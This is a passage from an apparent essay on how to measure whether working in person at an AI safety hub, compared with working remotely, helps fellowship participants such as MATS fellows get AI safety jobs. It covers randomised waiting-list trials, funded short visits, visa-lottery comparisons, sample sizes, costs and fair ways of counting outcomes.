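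Using an earlier stage of the selection would be a mistake, even though the scores there are more precise. Suppose one in ten applicants who just reach the mentors gets an offer, and the fellowship raises a person's chance of a job by 30 percentage points. Reaching the mentors would then raise that chance by only three points, and MATS would need to follow more than 7,000 people to detect the difference reliably.

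Many people whom MATS rejects go on to another fellowship, so the comparison would measure MATS against the next best option. It also couldn't separate the effect of the city from the effects of the mentor, the stipend and having MATS on a CV.

#### Random places on the waiting list

To isolate the effect of location, a programme could offer extra fellowships to people on its waiting list who are willing and able to work either in a hub or at home. It would then draw lots to decide who works in the hub. Both groups would get the same stipend, compute and mentors, and an hour of mentoring a week. Nobody would lose a fellowship they would otherwise have had.

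Campos and colleagues mention a precedent for such trials, a randomised trial of a mentoring workshop for female assistant professors in the US that measured the workshop's effect on their publications and grants. The Harvard experiment also shows that a working grant programme can add random assignment and still serve its normal purpose.

The main difficulty would be enrolling enough people. If each of MATS's three cohorts a year had a waiting list of 63 people, as the summer 2026 cohort did, and half of them agreed to take part, the trial would enroll about 95 people a year. The table assumes that 80% of the in-person group would have full-time AI safety jobs after 18 months. It shows how many people the trial would need for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

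| Remote fellows with jobs | Difference | People needed in total | Years to recruit them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 points | 160 | 1.7 |
| 65% | 15 points | 270 | 2.8 |
| 70% | 10 points | 580 | 6.1 |

MATS could therefore detect a large effect within a few years, but detecting a 10-point effect would require several programmes to pool their results. Stipends for 95 extra fellows, at $6,400 a month for 12 weeks, would cost about $1.8 million a year, before compute, housing and staff. MATS could save much of this by asking people it has already accepted whether they would agree to be randomly assigned a place to work, though fewer would probably agree.

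#### A cheaper trial of a month's visit

Funders could also test short visits. SPAR's participants already work with mentors remotely, so Kairos could offer a funded month at a shared office in Berkeley or London to a random half of those interested. At $3,200 each, the size of BlueDot's average Rapid Grant, 135 trips would cost $432,000. A month would probably have a smaller effect than a whole fellowship, so the trial might not detect the effect without also recording earlier results, such as interviews, references from people in the hub and further grants.

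Visas would complicate the trial. If Kairos included only people who could already travel, the results might not apply to a researcher in Lagos or Bangalore. If it included everyone and some couldn't get visas, the trial would measure the effect of being offered a trip, which may be more useful to a funder deciding whether to pay for trips.

#### Visa lotteries and other accidents

In AI safety, the H-1B lottery may already be causing moves like the Paris ones. Foreign staff who win can stay in the US, while some who lose have to leave or work from abroad. Researchers would need to compare winners and losers at the same wage level, since higher wages improve the odds of winning. Any one AI safety organisation has very few such cases, but a field-wide survey repeated over several years might find enough to be useful.

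#### Counting the results fairly

In any of these trials, organisers should decide in advance what counts as an AI safety job, and have someone who doesn't know where each person worked during the trial judge which jobs qualify. They should trace everyone, including people who dropped out, and analyse them in their original groups. If a remote fellow pays for their own flight to Berkeley and finds a job there, moving them into the in-person group would bring back the selection effect that the random draw removed.

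Organisers should also count the total number of jobs. Suppose each group has 100 people, 60 of whom would have found work without the trial. If contacts in the hub help ten in-person fellows get posts that remote fellows would otherwise have got, the result would be 70 against 50. The in-person fellows would have a real 20-point advantage, but the field would still have hired 120 people in total. To check for this, organisers could ask employers who else they considered and whether they would have filled the post anyway.
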